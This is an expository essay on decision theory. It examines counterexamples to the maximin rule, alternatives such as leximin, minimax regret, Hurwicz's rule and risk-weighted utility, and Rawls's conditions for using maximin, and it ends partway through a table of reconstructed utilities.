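# Counterexamples to the maximin rule: when it is a mistake to look only at the worst outcome

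## How the maximin rule chooses, and where it chooses badly

The maximin rule applies when a person knows what might happen but not how likely any of it is. Under the rule, the right act is the one with the best worst outcome. Statisticians and economists took it up in the 1940s. It later reached a much wider audience through moral philosophy, when Rawls (1999) drew on it in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, to argue for a principle that ranks societies by how their worst-off members fare. Critics answer with cases, some needing only four numbers to describe, in which a person who follows the rule gives up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny loss.

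### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists lay out a choice as a table. Each row is an act the chooser could take, each column is a state the world might be in, and each cell is the outcome of that act in that state. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), a co-written guide for the forum LessWrong, takes an example from the philosopher Martin Peterson in which a homeowner can insure a $100,000 house against fire for $100.

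| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Insure | no house, $99,900 | house, −$100 |
| Do not insure | no house, $0 | house, $0 |

To apply maximin, the owner finds the worst outcome in each row and chooses the row whose worst outcome is best. With insurance, the worst outcome is a burnt house and $99,900. Without it, the worst outcome is a burnt house and no money, so the owner insures.

The owner needed only a ranking of the four outcomes. Theorists usually replace outcomes with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is to the chooser. On an ordinal scale, these numbers give only the ranking, such as that 12 is better than 6. On an interval scale, the differences also have meaning, so the step from 6 to 12 is as large as the step from 0 to 6. Maximin needs only an ordinal scale, which is convenient because people often know which of two outcomes they prefer without knowing by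 how much.

The insurance table already shows the drawback of this convenience. Suppose the insurer raises the premium to $99,999. An owner who values the house at its market price and buys the policy now ends up, fire or no fire, one dollar better off than an owner whose uninsured house burns down. Under maximin the owner should still buy, because the worst outcome with the policy is one dollar better than the worst outcome without it.

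People insuring a house need not be ignorant of the probabilities, since insurers publish figures on how often houses burn. A choice in which the chooser knows the probabilities is a decision under risk, and there most theorists recommend maximising expected utility. This means multiplying each of an act's utilities by its probability, adding the results, and choosing the act with the highest sum, which requires an interval scale. Maximin is a rule for decisions under ignorance. In *Decisions under ignorance*, the third chapter of *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, Peterson defines these as cases where the chooser knows the alternatives and their possible outcomes but cannot assign any probabilities to the states. His example is Jane, who is having dinner in a newly opened bistro. A first-class chef would make lovely monkfish, but it is hard to cook and the starter was poor. Almost any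 kitchen can produce an edible hamburger. Jane feels that she knows too little about the place to put a probability on good monkfish. If she follows maximin, she compares a badly cooked monkfish with an edible hamburger and orders the hamburger, which seems sensible.

The statistician Abraham Wald brought the rule into decision theory. In the 1940s he treated the choice of a statistical procedure as a game against nature, and he gave the full theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The rule fits most naturally in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A rational opponent will leave a player with the minimum of whichever option that player picks, which is why the encyclopedia entry *Maximin Principle* calls the strategy more clearly rational in such games.

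In a zero-sum game, a player who prepares for the worst state is correctly predicting what the opponent will do. But nature is not an opponent, and Jane's chef has no interest in spoiling her evening. Rawls says that his principles of justice are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy will assign that person's place, but he adds that the people in his thought experiment do not believe in such an enemy and should not reason from false premises. When there is no opponent, the rule needs some other justification.

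### A trivial loss against an enormous gain

The logician Michael Resnik's textbook *Choices* (1987) contains the standard counterexample.

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | $1.50 | $1.75 |
| A2 | $1.00 | $10,000 |

The row minimums are $1.50 and $1.00, so a person who follows maximin takes A1, which has the higher minimum. That person gives up a chance at $10,000 to avoid a possible loss of fifty cents. Replacing the $10,000 with $1.76 or ten billion dollars would not change the row minimums. Maximin uses only the ordinal scale, which ranks the outcomes but ignores the size of the differences between them, so any change to the numbers that keeps their order leaves the choice the same.

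Anyone can manufacture more of these. Take a safe act that pays some amount *c* in every state. Set against it a risky act that pays slightly less than *c* in one state and a much larger amount *M* in all the others. The safe act has the higher minimum, so maximin selects it however large *M* is, however small the shortfall, and however many states pay *M*. crazy88, drawing heavily on the textbooks by Resnik and Peterson, gives an example in its purest form: a sure $1.01 against an act that pays either $1 or $10,001.01. There the follower of the rule forgoes an extra $10,000 to protect one cent. (The example is aimed at leximin, a refinement that breaks ties by looking at the second-worst outcome. No tie arises here, so the two rules agree.)

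In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines two people who come across a discarded plastic bag in a park. One of them, who knows no more about the bag than the other, proposes a bet in which the other person loses a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green ink, and wins a million pounds if it does not. The worst outcome of accepting is losing a penny, and the worst outcome of declining is losing nothing, so a follower of maximin declines. Schwarz calls maximin "a terrible rule".

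Rawls knew the problem and put it more mathematically than his critics did. In section 26 he asks the reader to consider a whole sequence of tables, one for each natural number *n*:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | *n* |
| Row 2 | 1/*n* | 1 |

Since 1/*n* is always more than 0, maximin selects row 2 in every table. When *n* is 2, the first row yields 0 or 2 and the second yields 1/2 or 1, so a cautious person might well take the second. When *n* is 1,000, the second row guarantees at least a thousandth of a unit, while the first could yield 1,000 units. Rawls accepts that choosing the second row becomes irrational somewhere along the sequence. His version is useful because the change is gradual. Critics and defenders can disagree about where the rule stops being reasonable, but both have to admit that it does at some point.

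Rawls treats the tables as an analogy to an objection against his own difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they improve the position of the worst off. According to the objection, it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving a billion dollars to the better placed should depend on whether the least favoured gain or lose a penny. Rawls replies that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities. It operates alongside equal liberty and fair equality of opportunity, in a competitive economy with an open class system, and he thinks such a choice will not come up under those institutions. Whether or not he is right about economies, his reply does not answer the objection that the tables raise to maximin itself. He had conceded a few pages earlier that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", and he defends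 it only for situations with certain special features.

The rule also goes wrong when a person can find things out before choosing, a point Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak made in the 1950s. Suppose that in Resnik's table the chooser can pay one cent to learn whether S1 or S2 holds. Someone who pays will take A1 on learning S1 and end up with $1.49, or take A2 on learning S2 and end up with $9,999.99. "Pay, then choose" is now a third act with a minimum of $1.49, a cent less than the minimum of A1. So the follower of maximin refuses to spend a cent on a fact that could be worth nearly $10,000, and would be indifferent to hearing it for free. Under the rule, information has value only when it improves the worst case, which it cannot do in tables like Resnik's. It can in others. If one act pays $10 in S1 and nothing in S2, and the other does the reverse, knowing the state raises the guaranteed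 result from nothing to $10, and a maximin chooser would pay almost that much to know.

### Two jobs and a flight

The economist John Harsanyi, the rule's best-known critic, gives a different kind of example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a review of Rawls's book. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so taking it would mean flying there, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. Because death is worse than a bad job, a follower of maximin stays in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job.

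Harsanyi argues that the rule violates a continuity requirement, because it is irrational to let a choice depend wholly on an unlikely misfortune regardless of how little probability one gives it. Suppose death has utility 0, the poor job 0.99 and the excellent job 1. If *p* is the probability of a crash, the expected utility of going to Chicago is 1 − *p*, so the Chicago job is the better choice as long as *p* is below one in a hundred. As the plane gets safer, the expected utility of going rises smoothly towards 1. Under maximin, the value of going is 0 whether *p* is a half or one in a trillion, and it jumps to 1 only when *p* is exactly zero and a crash is no longer a possible outcome.

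Harsanyi adds that a person who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. This is probably not quite right, because it depends on an assumption he makes in passing, that the New Yorker who stays has no chance of dying soon from any other cause. Without that assumption, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, so the two rows tie and maximin favors neither. The same applies to crossing the street, since people who stay home can die there too. So in ordinary life the rule's main defect may be that it often fails to decide between options, rather than that it requires absurd timidity.

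Harsanyi also holds that maximin looks good exactly when it selects an act whose expected utility is as high, or almost as high, as that of any alternative. Rawls's own illustration of the rule fits this well. In hundreds of dollars, its three acts pay −7, 8 or 12; −8, 7 or 14; and 5, 6 or 8. Maximin selects the third, which guarantees a gain of at least $500. The third act also has the highest simple average, about 6.3 compared with about 4.3 for each of the others. Harsanyi further claims that whenever the two rules diverge widely, expected utility always gives the reasonable answer. His examples support the claim without proving it, and a defender of maximin will point out that expected utility gives no answer until somebody supplies the probabilities.

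### Whether the cases smuggle in probabilities

The main reply to the counterexamples is that maximin is meant for people who have no view of the probabilities, while a gain looks "almost certain", or a loss "remote", only to someone who has one. The reply succeeds against Harsanyi's example, at least on the usual definitions, because the traveller knows that the probability of a crash is very small, which makes the choice a decision under risk. Without that information, the example loses its force. Someone who would have to board an aircraft of unknown make to take the better job, with no idea whether such aircraft usually arrive, does not look foolish for keeping the dull one.

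But not every defender of worst-case reasoning can use this reply. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, a paper on views such as Rawls's difference principle and the precautionary principle, distinguishes two ways of supporting them. The first is that people cannot assign sharp probabilities and should then decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is risk-avoidance, which gives extra weight to the worse scenarios even when the probabilities are available. Anyone who takes the second approach is applying the rule to known risks, and so has to answer Harsanyi's New Yorker example directly.

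The reply is much weaker against Resnik's example. His table labels the two states only S1 and S2, so nothing in their description suggests that either is likely, yet people still prefer A2. Schwarz gives no probabilities for the contents of his bag either, but a defender can fairly answer that readers supply their own, since everyone knows roughly what turns up in litter and doesn't expect lettered tetrahedra.

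Let *L* be what the gambler loses in the bad state by not playing safe, *G* what the gambler gains in the good state, and *q* the probability of the good state. The gamble has the higher expected monetary payoff whenever *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently, whenever *q* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*).

| Case | Loss in the bad state | Gain in the good state | Gamble is better if the chance of the good state exceeds |
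|---|---|---|---|
| Resnik's table | $0.50 | $9,998.25 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| The one-cent table in crazy88 | $0.01 | $10,000 | about 1 in a million |
| The bag in Schwarz | £0.01 | £1,000,000 | about 1 in 100 million |
| The sequence in Rawls, *n* = 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 in 91 |
| The sequence in Rawls, *n* = 1,000 | 0.001 | 999 | about 1 in a million |

The case against A1 therefore holds unless the probability of S2 is below about one in twenty thousand, and nothing in the table gives the chooser grounds for thinking it is that low. A defender may say that even "more than one in twenty thousand" is a probability judgement, which a truly ignorant person cannot make. That may be right, but then the same person has no grounds for acting as if almost sure of S1. The defender can insist that taking A1 expresses only caution, not a belief about S1. This seems a fair description of what maximin choosers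 are doing, but it does not make it any wiser to be so cautious over fifty cents.

Schwarz draws a more radical conclusion. He doubts that there are any real situations in which people cannot assign probabilities, even vague ones, and he thinks the badness of rules like maximin explains why: there is no good way to decide without them. Part of his case comes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Gustafsson, in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, considers how to choose without subjective probabilities, and as Schwarz reports the result, no rule for such choices can meet five attractive conditions at once:

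- Preferences are transitive: if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*.
- Adding a further option does not change the preference between two options already there.
- An act that is at least as good in every state and better in some state is preferred. (This is dominance.)
- If two acts are the only options and differ only in which of two states yields which outcome, they are equally good.
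- Splitting one state into two makes no difference.

Maximin violates dominance. An act that pays 1 or 99 dominates one that pays 1 or 2, but the rule ranks them equally because both have a minimum of 1. Maximin meets the other four conditions. The last of these, that a ranking should not depend on how the states are divided, has some value, but Gustafsson proposes giving it up and following the Laplace Rule, under which the chooser gives every state an equal probability and then maximises expected utility. Under that rule, a traveller who divides the weather into rain and no rain gives rain a probability of one half, while one who divides it into heavy rain, moderate rain and none gives it two thirds. Gustafsson answers with a test for which states to count as distinct. Schwarz suspects that following the test leads to bad decisions. After seeing a thousand ravens, all black, a person who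 used it would apparently bet that the next one will not be black, because there are so many more ways of not being black.

Schwarz admits that he has not shown every rule for ignorance to be terrible. He allows that some version of the Laplace Rule, one that gives states equal probability only where the evidence is neutral between them, may be acceptable. But he does not count it as a rule for ignorance, because a person who follows it first adopts degrees of belief and then acts on them. The argument still has a gap. Even if Jane would decide better with a probability, it doesn't follow that she has one, or that any number she came up with would be more than a guess. If Schwarz is nevertheless right, the reply about smuggled probabilities fails, because its defenders save maximin from Harsanyi by confining it to decisions under ignorance, and there would be no such decisions.

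### What the money amounts assume

All of these cases except Harsanyi's have outcomes in money, which is a poor measure of how good an outcome is. crazy88 describes someone with no savings for whom getting nothing has utility 0, a million dollars 1,000 and three million 1,500. For this person, a sure million is better than an even chance of three million or nothing. The gamble pays half a million dollars more on average, but its expected utility is only 750. A defender of maximin might hope to explain away the counterexamples in the same way, because the ten-thousandth dollar is worth less than the first.

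The objection requires only that the gain from $1.75 to $10,000 matter much more to the chooser than the loss from $1.50 to $1.00, which is true of nearly anyone. It still holds if utility has a ceiling, so that past some point more money adds nothing. A ceiling stops the critic from making the prize ever larger, but the critic can keep the prize fixed and shrink the loss instead. Suppose one act yields a utility of 1/*n* for certain, and another yields either 0 or 1. Maximin chooses the first. As *n* grows, the possible gain it gives up approaches 1, and the loss it prevents approaches 0.

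The critic has to assume an interval scale, because an ordinal scale doesn't show whether one difference is larger than another. A strict defender of maximin could reject the counterexamples on that ground alone. But that defence would be strange coming from someone who knows that fifty cents matters less than $10,000, since they would have to ignore this to follow the rule.

The money examples cannot rule out a chooser for whom fifty cents matters. Suppose that Resnik's chooser is ill, that the medicine costs $1.50, and that there is no other way to get it in time. Then $1.00 means death and $1.50 means recovery, so taking A1 looks sensible. The dollar amounts in the table are the same, but in utilities the small loss has become a disaster and the large gain a small one. Rawls defends maximin for choosers like this, who care little about what they might gain above the guaranteed minimum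 and could hardly accept what they might get below it.

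## Replacing the rule: leximin and other ways to weigh bad outcomes

The smallest repair to maximin is to break its ties. Maximin ranks (0, 5), an act that yields 0 in one state and 5 in the other, level with (0, 9), although the second dominates the first. Under leximin, short for lexical maximin, the chooser then compares the next-worst outcomes, 5 and 9, and takes (0, 9).

With more than two states, the chooser removes one copy of the minimum from each act and compares the worst outcomes that remain, repeating this until they differ. Removing every copy would reduce (0, 0, 1) to a single 1 and (0, 1, 1) to a pair of 1s, which would count as a tie even though (0, 1, 1) dominates. It would also reduce (0, 0, 2) to 2 and (0, 1, 2) to (1, 2), so the chooser would take (0, 0, 2), the dominated act. Removing only one zero from each leaves (0, 2) and (1, 2), and (0, 1, 2) wins. Leximin applied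 correctly never goes against dominance, because when each act's outcomes are listed from worst to best, a dominating act is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one.

### What the tie-breaker leaves alone, and what it adds

Leximin departs from maximin only when the worst outcomes tie exactly. In Resnik's table they differ by fifty cents, so the first comparison settles the choice and leximin selects A1, as maximin does. Leximin ranks (0, 9) above (0, 5), but it ranks (0.001, 5) above (0, 9), and would still do so if the 9 were nine million.

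The tie-breaker also creates a counterexample that maximin did not have. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, compares an act that yields 5, 6 or 8 with one that yields 5, 5 or 36. The example is part of a critique of Rawls, whose difference principle has a lexical version. Maximin allows either act, since both have a worst outcome of 5. Leximin goes on to compare the second-worst outcomes, 6 and 5, and so requires (5, 6, 8), which gives up 28 in the third state to gain 1 in the second.

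Leximin also does worse than maximin in Harsanyi's example of a New Yorker who could fly to a better job in Chicago. As long as people who stay at home can die too, maximin doesn't decide between the two jobs. We can divide the possibilities into three states: the New Yorker dies of something unrelated, the plane crashes, or neither happens. In these states, staying yields death, the dull job and the dull job, while flying yields death, death and the good job. The worst outcomes are equal, so leximin compares the second-worst, which are the dull job for staying and death for flying. It therefore favors staying, however safe the plane is. Harsanyi's remark that a person who took maximin seriously could never cross a street was probably too harsh a criticism of maximin, but it looks about right for leximin.

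### How many states there are

Leximin's ranking can depend on how finely the possible outcomes are described. Suppose a farmer who knows nothing about next year's weather can plant rice, which pays 2 in a wet year and 1 in a dry one, or millet, which pays 1 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one. Leximin ranks the crops equally. The farmer then divides dry years into hot and cool ones, which doesn't change what either crop pays. Rice becomes (2, 1, 1) and millet (1, 2, 2). The worst payoffs are still equal, but the second-worst is 1 for rice and 2 for millet, so leximin now favors millet. If the farmer had divided wet years instead, it would have favored rice.

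Gustafsson proves that no rule can meet all five of his conditions, so any rule that avoids this problem runs into another. His proof uses the same numbers as the farmer's crops and adds a third act. For the farmer, this could be planting sorghum, which yields 2 in a wet or hot dry year and 1 in a cool dry year.

| | Wet | Dry and hot | Dry and cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Millet | 1 | 2 | 2 |
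| Sorghum | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. When there are only two states, wet and dry, rice and millet differ only in which state yields which outcome, so they are equally good.
2. Splitting the dry state makes no difference, so they are still equally good.
3. Adding sorghum does not change the preference between them.
4. Millet and sorghum, taken on their own, differ only by a swap of the wet and the cool dry state, so they are equally good, and they remain so when rice is also available.
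5. By transitivity, rice and sorghum are equally good. But sorghum dominates rice, since it pays more in a hot dry year and the same otherwise.

A follower of maximin accepts every step, because all three crops have a minimum of 1, and so breaks the dominance condition. A follower of leximin keeps dominance by rejecting step 2, but so breaks the condition that splitting a state makes no difference. The Laplace Rule, which gives every state an equal probability, breaks the same condition. In Gustafsson's example, (8, 2) has an average of 5 and (1, 7) an average of 4, but splitting the second state in two changes the averages to 4 and 5, which reverses the ranking. Critics have long treated this as the decisive objection to the Laplace Rule. Gustafsson replies that the objection would also rule out all the plausible rivals. A defender of leximin, at least, cannot consistently raise it, because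 leximin breaks the same condition.

Choosing between maximin and leximin therefore means choosing between axioms, and Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, works out which ones lead to which rule. The two rules share four assumptions:

- The acts form a consistent ranking, which does not shift when the chooser gets more options.
- The labels on the states do not matter.
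- Only the order of the outcomes matters, and not the distances between them.
- The chooser is at least slightly pessimistic, and sometimes turns down the act with the best possible outcome.

Maskin derives maximin by also assuming that splitting a state never matters, that an act better in every state is preferable, and that choices are continuous. Continuity means that if an act is best in every table of a sequence, it is still among the best in the table the sequence approaches. Leximin is not continuous, because it ranks (1/*n*, 5) above (0, 9) for every *n* but ranks (0, 5) below (0, 9).

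To get leximin, Maskin adds full dominance and a rule that the chooser may disregard any state in which all the acts yield the same outcome. Maximin violates the second condition. It ranks (2, 3) above (1, 5), but ranks the two acts equally if both also yield 0 in a third state. Leximin satisfies the condition about splitting states only in a weakened form, which applies when no outcome of one act is exactly as good as an outcome of another. In those cases leximin never uses its tie-breaker. This is awkward for anyone who adopts leximin because of complete ignorance, since Maskin thinks the full splitting condition captures complete ignorance better than any other.

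Maskin also shows that without the assumption of pessimism, the other axioms for leximin allow only leximin and leximax, which compares the best outcomes first. So a person who accepts those axioms and uses only the order of the outcomes has to be an extreme pessimist or an extreme optimist.

### Four rules that use the size of the stakes

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, requires no probabilities. An act's regret in a state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state, and the chooser takes the act whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. If the dollars in Resnik's table are utilities, A2's largest regret is $0.50, in S1, and A1's is $9,998.25,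 in S2, so the chooser takes A2.

But the answer depends on which other acts are available. Suppose the chooser learns of a third act, A3, that pays $20,000 in S1 and loses $30,000 in S2.

| | Regret in S1 | Regret in S2 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $19,998.50 | $9,998.25 | $19,998.50 |
| A2 | $19,999.00 | $0 | $19,999.00 |
| A3 | $0 | $40,000.00 | $40,000.00 |

A1 now has the smallest maximum regret, by fifty cents. Adding A3 makes the chooser switch from A2 to A1, the same choice that made maximin look foolish, even though the chooser rejects A3.

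Some theorists accept this sort of dependence. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that robust choice inherently depends on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Schwarz mentions the economist Amartya Sen's argument that polite people need not meet these conditions either. A guest may take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one. But the extra apples change what it means to take one. A3 doesn't change what A1 and A2 pay, so it is hard to see why its availability should be a reason to give up a chance at $10,000.

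In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each act as *a* × best + (1 − *a*) × worst, where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how optimistic the chooser is. If *a* is 0, the rule is maximin. In Resnik's table A1 scores 1.50 + 0.25*a* and A2 scores 1.00 + 9,999*a*, so the rule picks A2 unless the chooser is almost completely pessimistic, with *a* below about 1 in 20,000.

Hurwicz's rule considers only the best and worst outcomes, so it ranks (1, 2, 100) level with (1, 99, 100) whatever the value of *a*. crazy88 also gives a six-state table from Peterson, in which one act yields 55, 18, 28, 10, 36 or 100 and the other yields 50, 87, 55, 90, 75 or 70. With *a* at 0.85, the first scores 86.5 and the second 84. The rule therefore ranks the first act higher, although it is worse by at least 27 in four of the six states and its simple average is about 41, compared with 71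 for the second.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post on a theorem by Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow, explains that this neglect of the middle follows from assumptions that look harmless. The acts (1, 1, 100) and (100, 100, 1) each give the same outcome in the first two states, so merging those states should make no difference. Merging them leaves (1, 100) and (100, 1), which differ only in which state yields which outcome. These are therefore equally good, and so are the original acts. Reordering (100, 100, 1) gives (1, 100, 100), which must then be as good as (1, 1, 100). Since (1, 2, 100) and (1, 99, 100) both lie between those two, they are equally good as well.

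*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, treats the theorem as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule, but the blog post's author now finds a focus on the extremes too restrictive. A reader commented under the post that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weight the middle cases, which seems to be the source of the difficulty.

A chooser who has some idea of the probabilities but can't settle on one figure can use a rule from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes their 1989 model, in which the chooser considers a set of probability assignments, finds each act's lowest expected utility over that set, and takes the act whose lowest figure is highest. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, illustrates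 the idea with a trip to the beach that has utility 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot. The trip's expected utility is 4.7 if the probabilities of cold, warm and hot weather are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and 3.3 if they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Someone who cannot decide between these forecasts, and is as averse to ambiguity as possible, values the trip at 3.3.

In Resnik's table, suppose the probability of S2 is between 0.1 and 0.9. The lowest expected utility of A2 is then 0.9 × $1.00 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,000.90, while that of A1 is about $1.53, so the rule chooses A2. It still chooses A2 as long as the lowest probability of S2 is above about 1 in 20,000. The rule becomes maximin in every table only if the range runs from 0 to 1, so that the chooser cannot rule out that the worst state is certain.

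The choice then depends entirely on the bottom of the range, which somebody has to supply. The rule can also lead a person to turn down both sides of a bet. Suppose one ticket pays $10 in S1 and another pays $10 in S2. With the range above, each has a lowest expected value of $1, so the chooser would refuse to pay $4 for either one alone, even though buying both for $8 would guarantee $10.

Buchak's own theory is for people who do have probabilities but still want to give the worse outcomes extra weight. Suppose the chances of cold, warm and hot weather are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The trip to the beach yields at least 2 for certain, 1 more with probability 0.8, and another 3 with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. A risk-avoidant person replaces each probability *p* with a smaller weight *r*(*p*). If *r*(*p*) is *p*², the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3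 = 3.12. With only two outcomes, the formula reduces to worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst). With the same *r*, A2 beats A1 in Resnik's table once the probability of S2 exceeds about 0.7%, which is still small, though about 140 times what a maximiser of expected utility would require.

Maximin is the limiting case in which *r*(*p*) is 0 for every probability below 1. Leximin has a similar place among such theories. According to *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), Mackenzie showed in 2024 that leximin reflects an axiom of maximal risk aversion. But Buchak, in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), thinks some attitudes to risk are unreasonable. She imagines someone who values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1, and failure at either at 0. If the chance of success is 10% in music and 99% in law, she considers either career a reasonable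 choice. If the chance in music is instead 98%, she says, choosing law would be overly cautious.

The price of her theory shows up in choices like the following, where the chooser holds one of a hundred lottery tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $3 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
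| D | nothing | $3 million | nothing |

For the person with no savings, nothing, $1 million and $3 million have utilities of 0, 1,000 and 1,500. If *r*(*p*) is again *p*², A is worth 1,000 and B about 985, while C is worth 12.1 and D 15, so this person prefers A to B but D to C. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice both options pay the same on those tickets. Under one of Savage's axioms, such a shared result must not affect the preference. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of the book in which Buchak sets out the theory, Ahmed points out that most people choose in this pattern, which economists call the Allais paradox. He adds that this may be irrelevant if the question is how people ought to choose. Buchak has to answer that the shared result does matter, because it determines whether ticket 1 is the only losing ticket or one of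 ninety.

| Rule | When the chooser takes A2 in Resnik's table | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | always, if A1 and A2 are the only acts | an added option can reverse the ranking |
| Hurwicz's rule | when the weight on the best outcome exceeds about 1 in 20,000 | everything between best and worst counts for nothing |
| Lowest expected utility over a range | when the lowest probability of S2 exceeds about 1 in 20,000 | somebody must supply the range |
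| Risk-weighted utility, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | when the probability of S2 exceeds about 0.7% | a result that the acts share can affect the choice |

All four rules avoid Resnik's counterexample under modest assumptions. But only minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule can be used by someone with no view of the probabilities, and they seem to have the most serious drawbacks.

### Two reasons to favor the worst case

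The last two rules in the table reflect different attitudes, which Buchak calls "conceptually independent". For example, suppose a better forecast for the trip to the beach settles the chances of cold, warm and hot weather at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The ambiguity-averse person, who valued the trip at 3.3, now values it at 4, because there is no longer a worse forecast to worry about. The risk-avoidant person still values it at 3.12. Someone with both attitudes would have valued the trip at only 2.61 before the better forecast.

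The two defences of worst-case reasoning in Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* rest on this distinction. If a town lies below a dam and engineers can say only that the dam's yearly chance of failure is between 0.1% and 5%, ambiguity aversion is a reason to plan as if it were 5%. Once they establish that the chance is exactly 1%, ambiguity aversion gives no reason for more caution than expected utility recommends. Risk avoidance still does, because it gives extra weight to the flood at any known probability. But when only the range is known, risk avoidance gives no recommendation until somebody picks a figure or combines it with a rule for ambiguity.

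Buchak shows that either attitude can support giving the worst case extra weight, but not all the weight. She argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for both Rawls's difference principle and the precautionary principle, because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to defenders of those principles. Her argument is persuasive for the difference principle, since people who care about the worst off care how badly those lives go, and would hardly stop caring if they learned exactly how many such lives there are. It is less persuasive for the precautionary principle, which people usually invoke because the science is unsettled.

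## Restricting the rule: Rawls's conditions and the precautionary principle

A defender can also keep maximin unchanged but limit when it is used, as Rawls does. He imagines people choosing principles for their society's basic institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life. He calls this the original position and holds that the principles people would agree to there are just.

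Rawls lists three features of a situation that make maximin plausible, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

1. The chooser does not know the probabilities, or has only very insecure estimates of them.
2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gaining more than maximin secures.
3. The other acts have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Each feature is a matter of degree, and Rawls thinks the case for maximin is strongest when all three are fully present.

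### What the conditions exclude

Rawls's own table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars, shows what difference the conditions make.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Act 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Act 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects Act 3, but whether that is wise depends on who is choosing. A rich person can easily absorb a loss of $800, so the third condition fails. But suppose the chooser needs $500 for rent to avoid being evicted tomorrow, and has little use for any money beyond that. Act 3 covers the rent in every state, while each of the other acts could leave the chooser homeless and in debt. If the chooser also has no idea which state holds, all three conditions are met.

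The penny-against-a-fortune cases fail the second and third conditions. In Resnik's table, almost anyone would care about the chance of $10,000 and could accept ending up with $1.00 instead of $1.50. A critic can't turn such a case into a counterexample to the restricted rule by raising the prize or shrinking the loss, because a larger prize makes the second condition fail more clearly and a smaller loss does the same for the third. Harsanyi's traveller does face an intolerable outcome, but knows that crashes are rare and badly wants the job in Chicago, so the first and second conditions fail.

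A drawback of this defence is that the chooser has to compare the size of the possible gains with the size of the possible losses to check the second and third conditions. People therefore need something close to an interval scale to find out whether they may use maximin, even though the rule itself does not require one.

### The original position and the worst off

Rawls argues that the original position has all three features to a very high degree. The veil of ignorance removes all knowledge of probabilities, and the choosers must be able to justify their decision to their descendants. His two principles, which secure equal basic liberties first and then regulate economic inequality, guarantee a minimum that he considers satisfactory. The main alternative, maximising average utility, might under some conditions justify serfdom or other serious losses of liberty.

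Rawls claims only "a relation" between his principles and the maximin rule, because the people in the original position cannot even list the possible states of their society, let alone fill in a table of outcomes.

The difference principle is easy to confuse with the maximin rule because it also concerns a minimum, the position of the worst off. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), written after economists had begun to apply the principle to income tax, Rawls calls the criterion of fairness and the rule for choice "two very different things". He sets out to defend the criterion without relying on the rule.

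A person who uses the maximin rule compares possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. A chance of winning $10,000 can compensate someone for risking fifty cents, because the same person bears the risk and might get the prize. When a society applies the difference principle, people occupy every position, and a rich person's gain of a billion dollars does not compensate the poor person who lost a penny. One can therefore reject maximin as a rule for choice and still think that the worst off should come first, and a good argument for the difference principle need not be an argument for maximin.

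### How little the extra gains must matter

Harsanyi objects that maximin is reasonable only where it agrees with expected utility. Whether a restricted maximin escapes this objection depends on how the conditions change the numbers. Hubin reconstructs the utilities that Rawls must have in mind for his table, assuming that the chooser needs at least $500.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
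| Act 1 | −7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Act 2 | −8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Act 3 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

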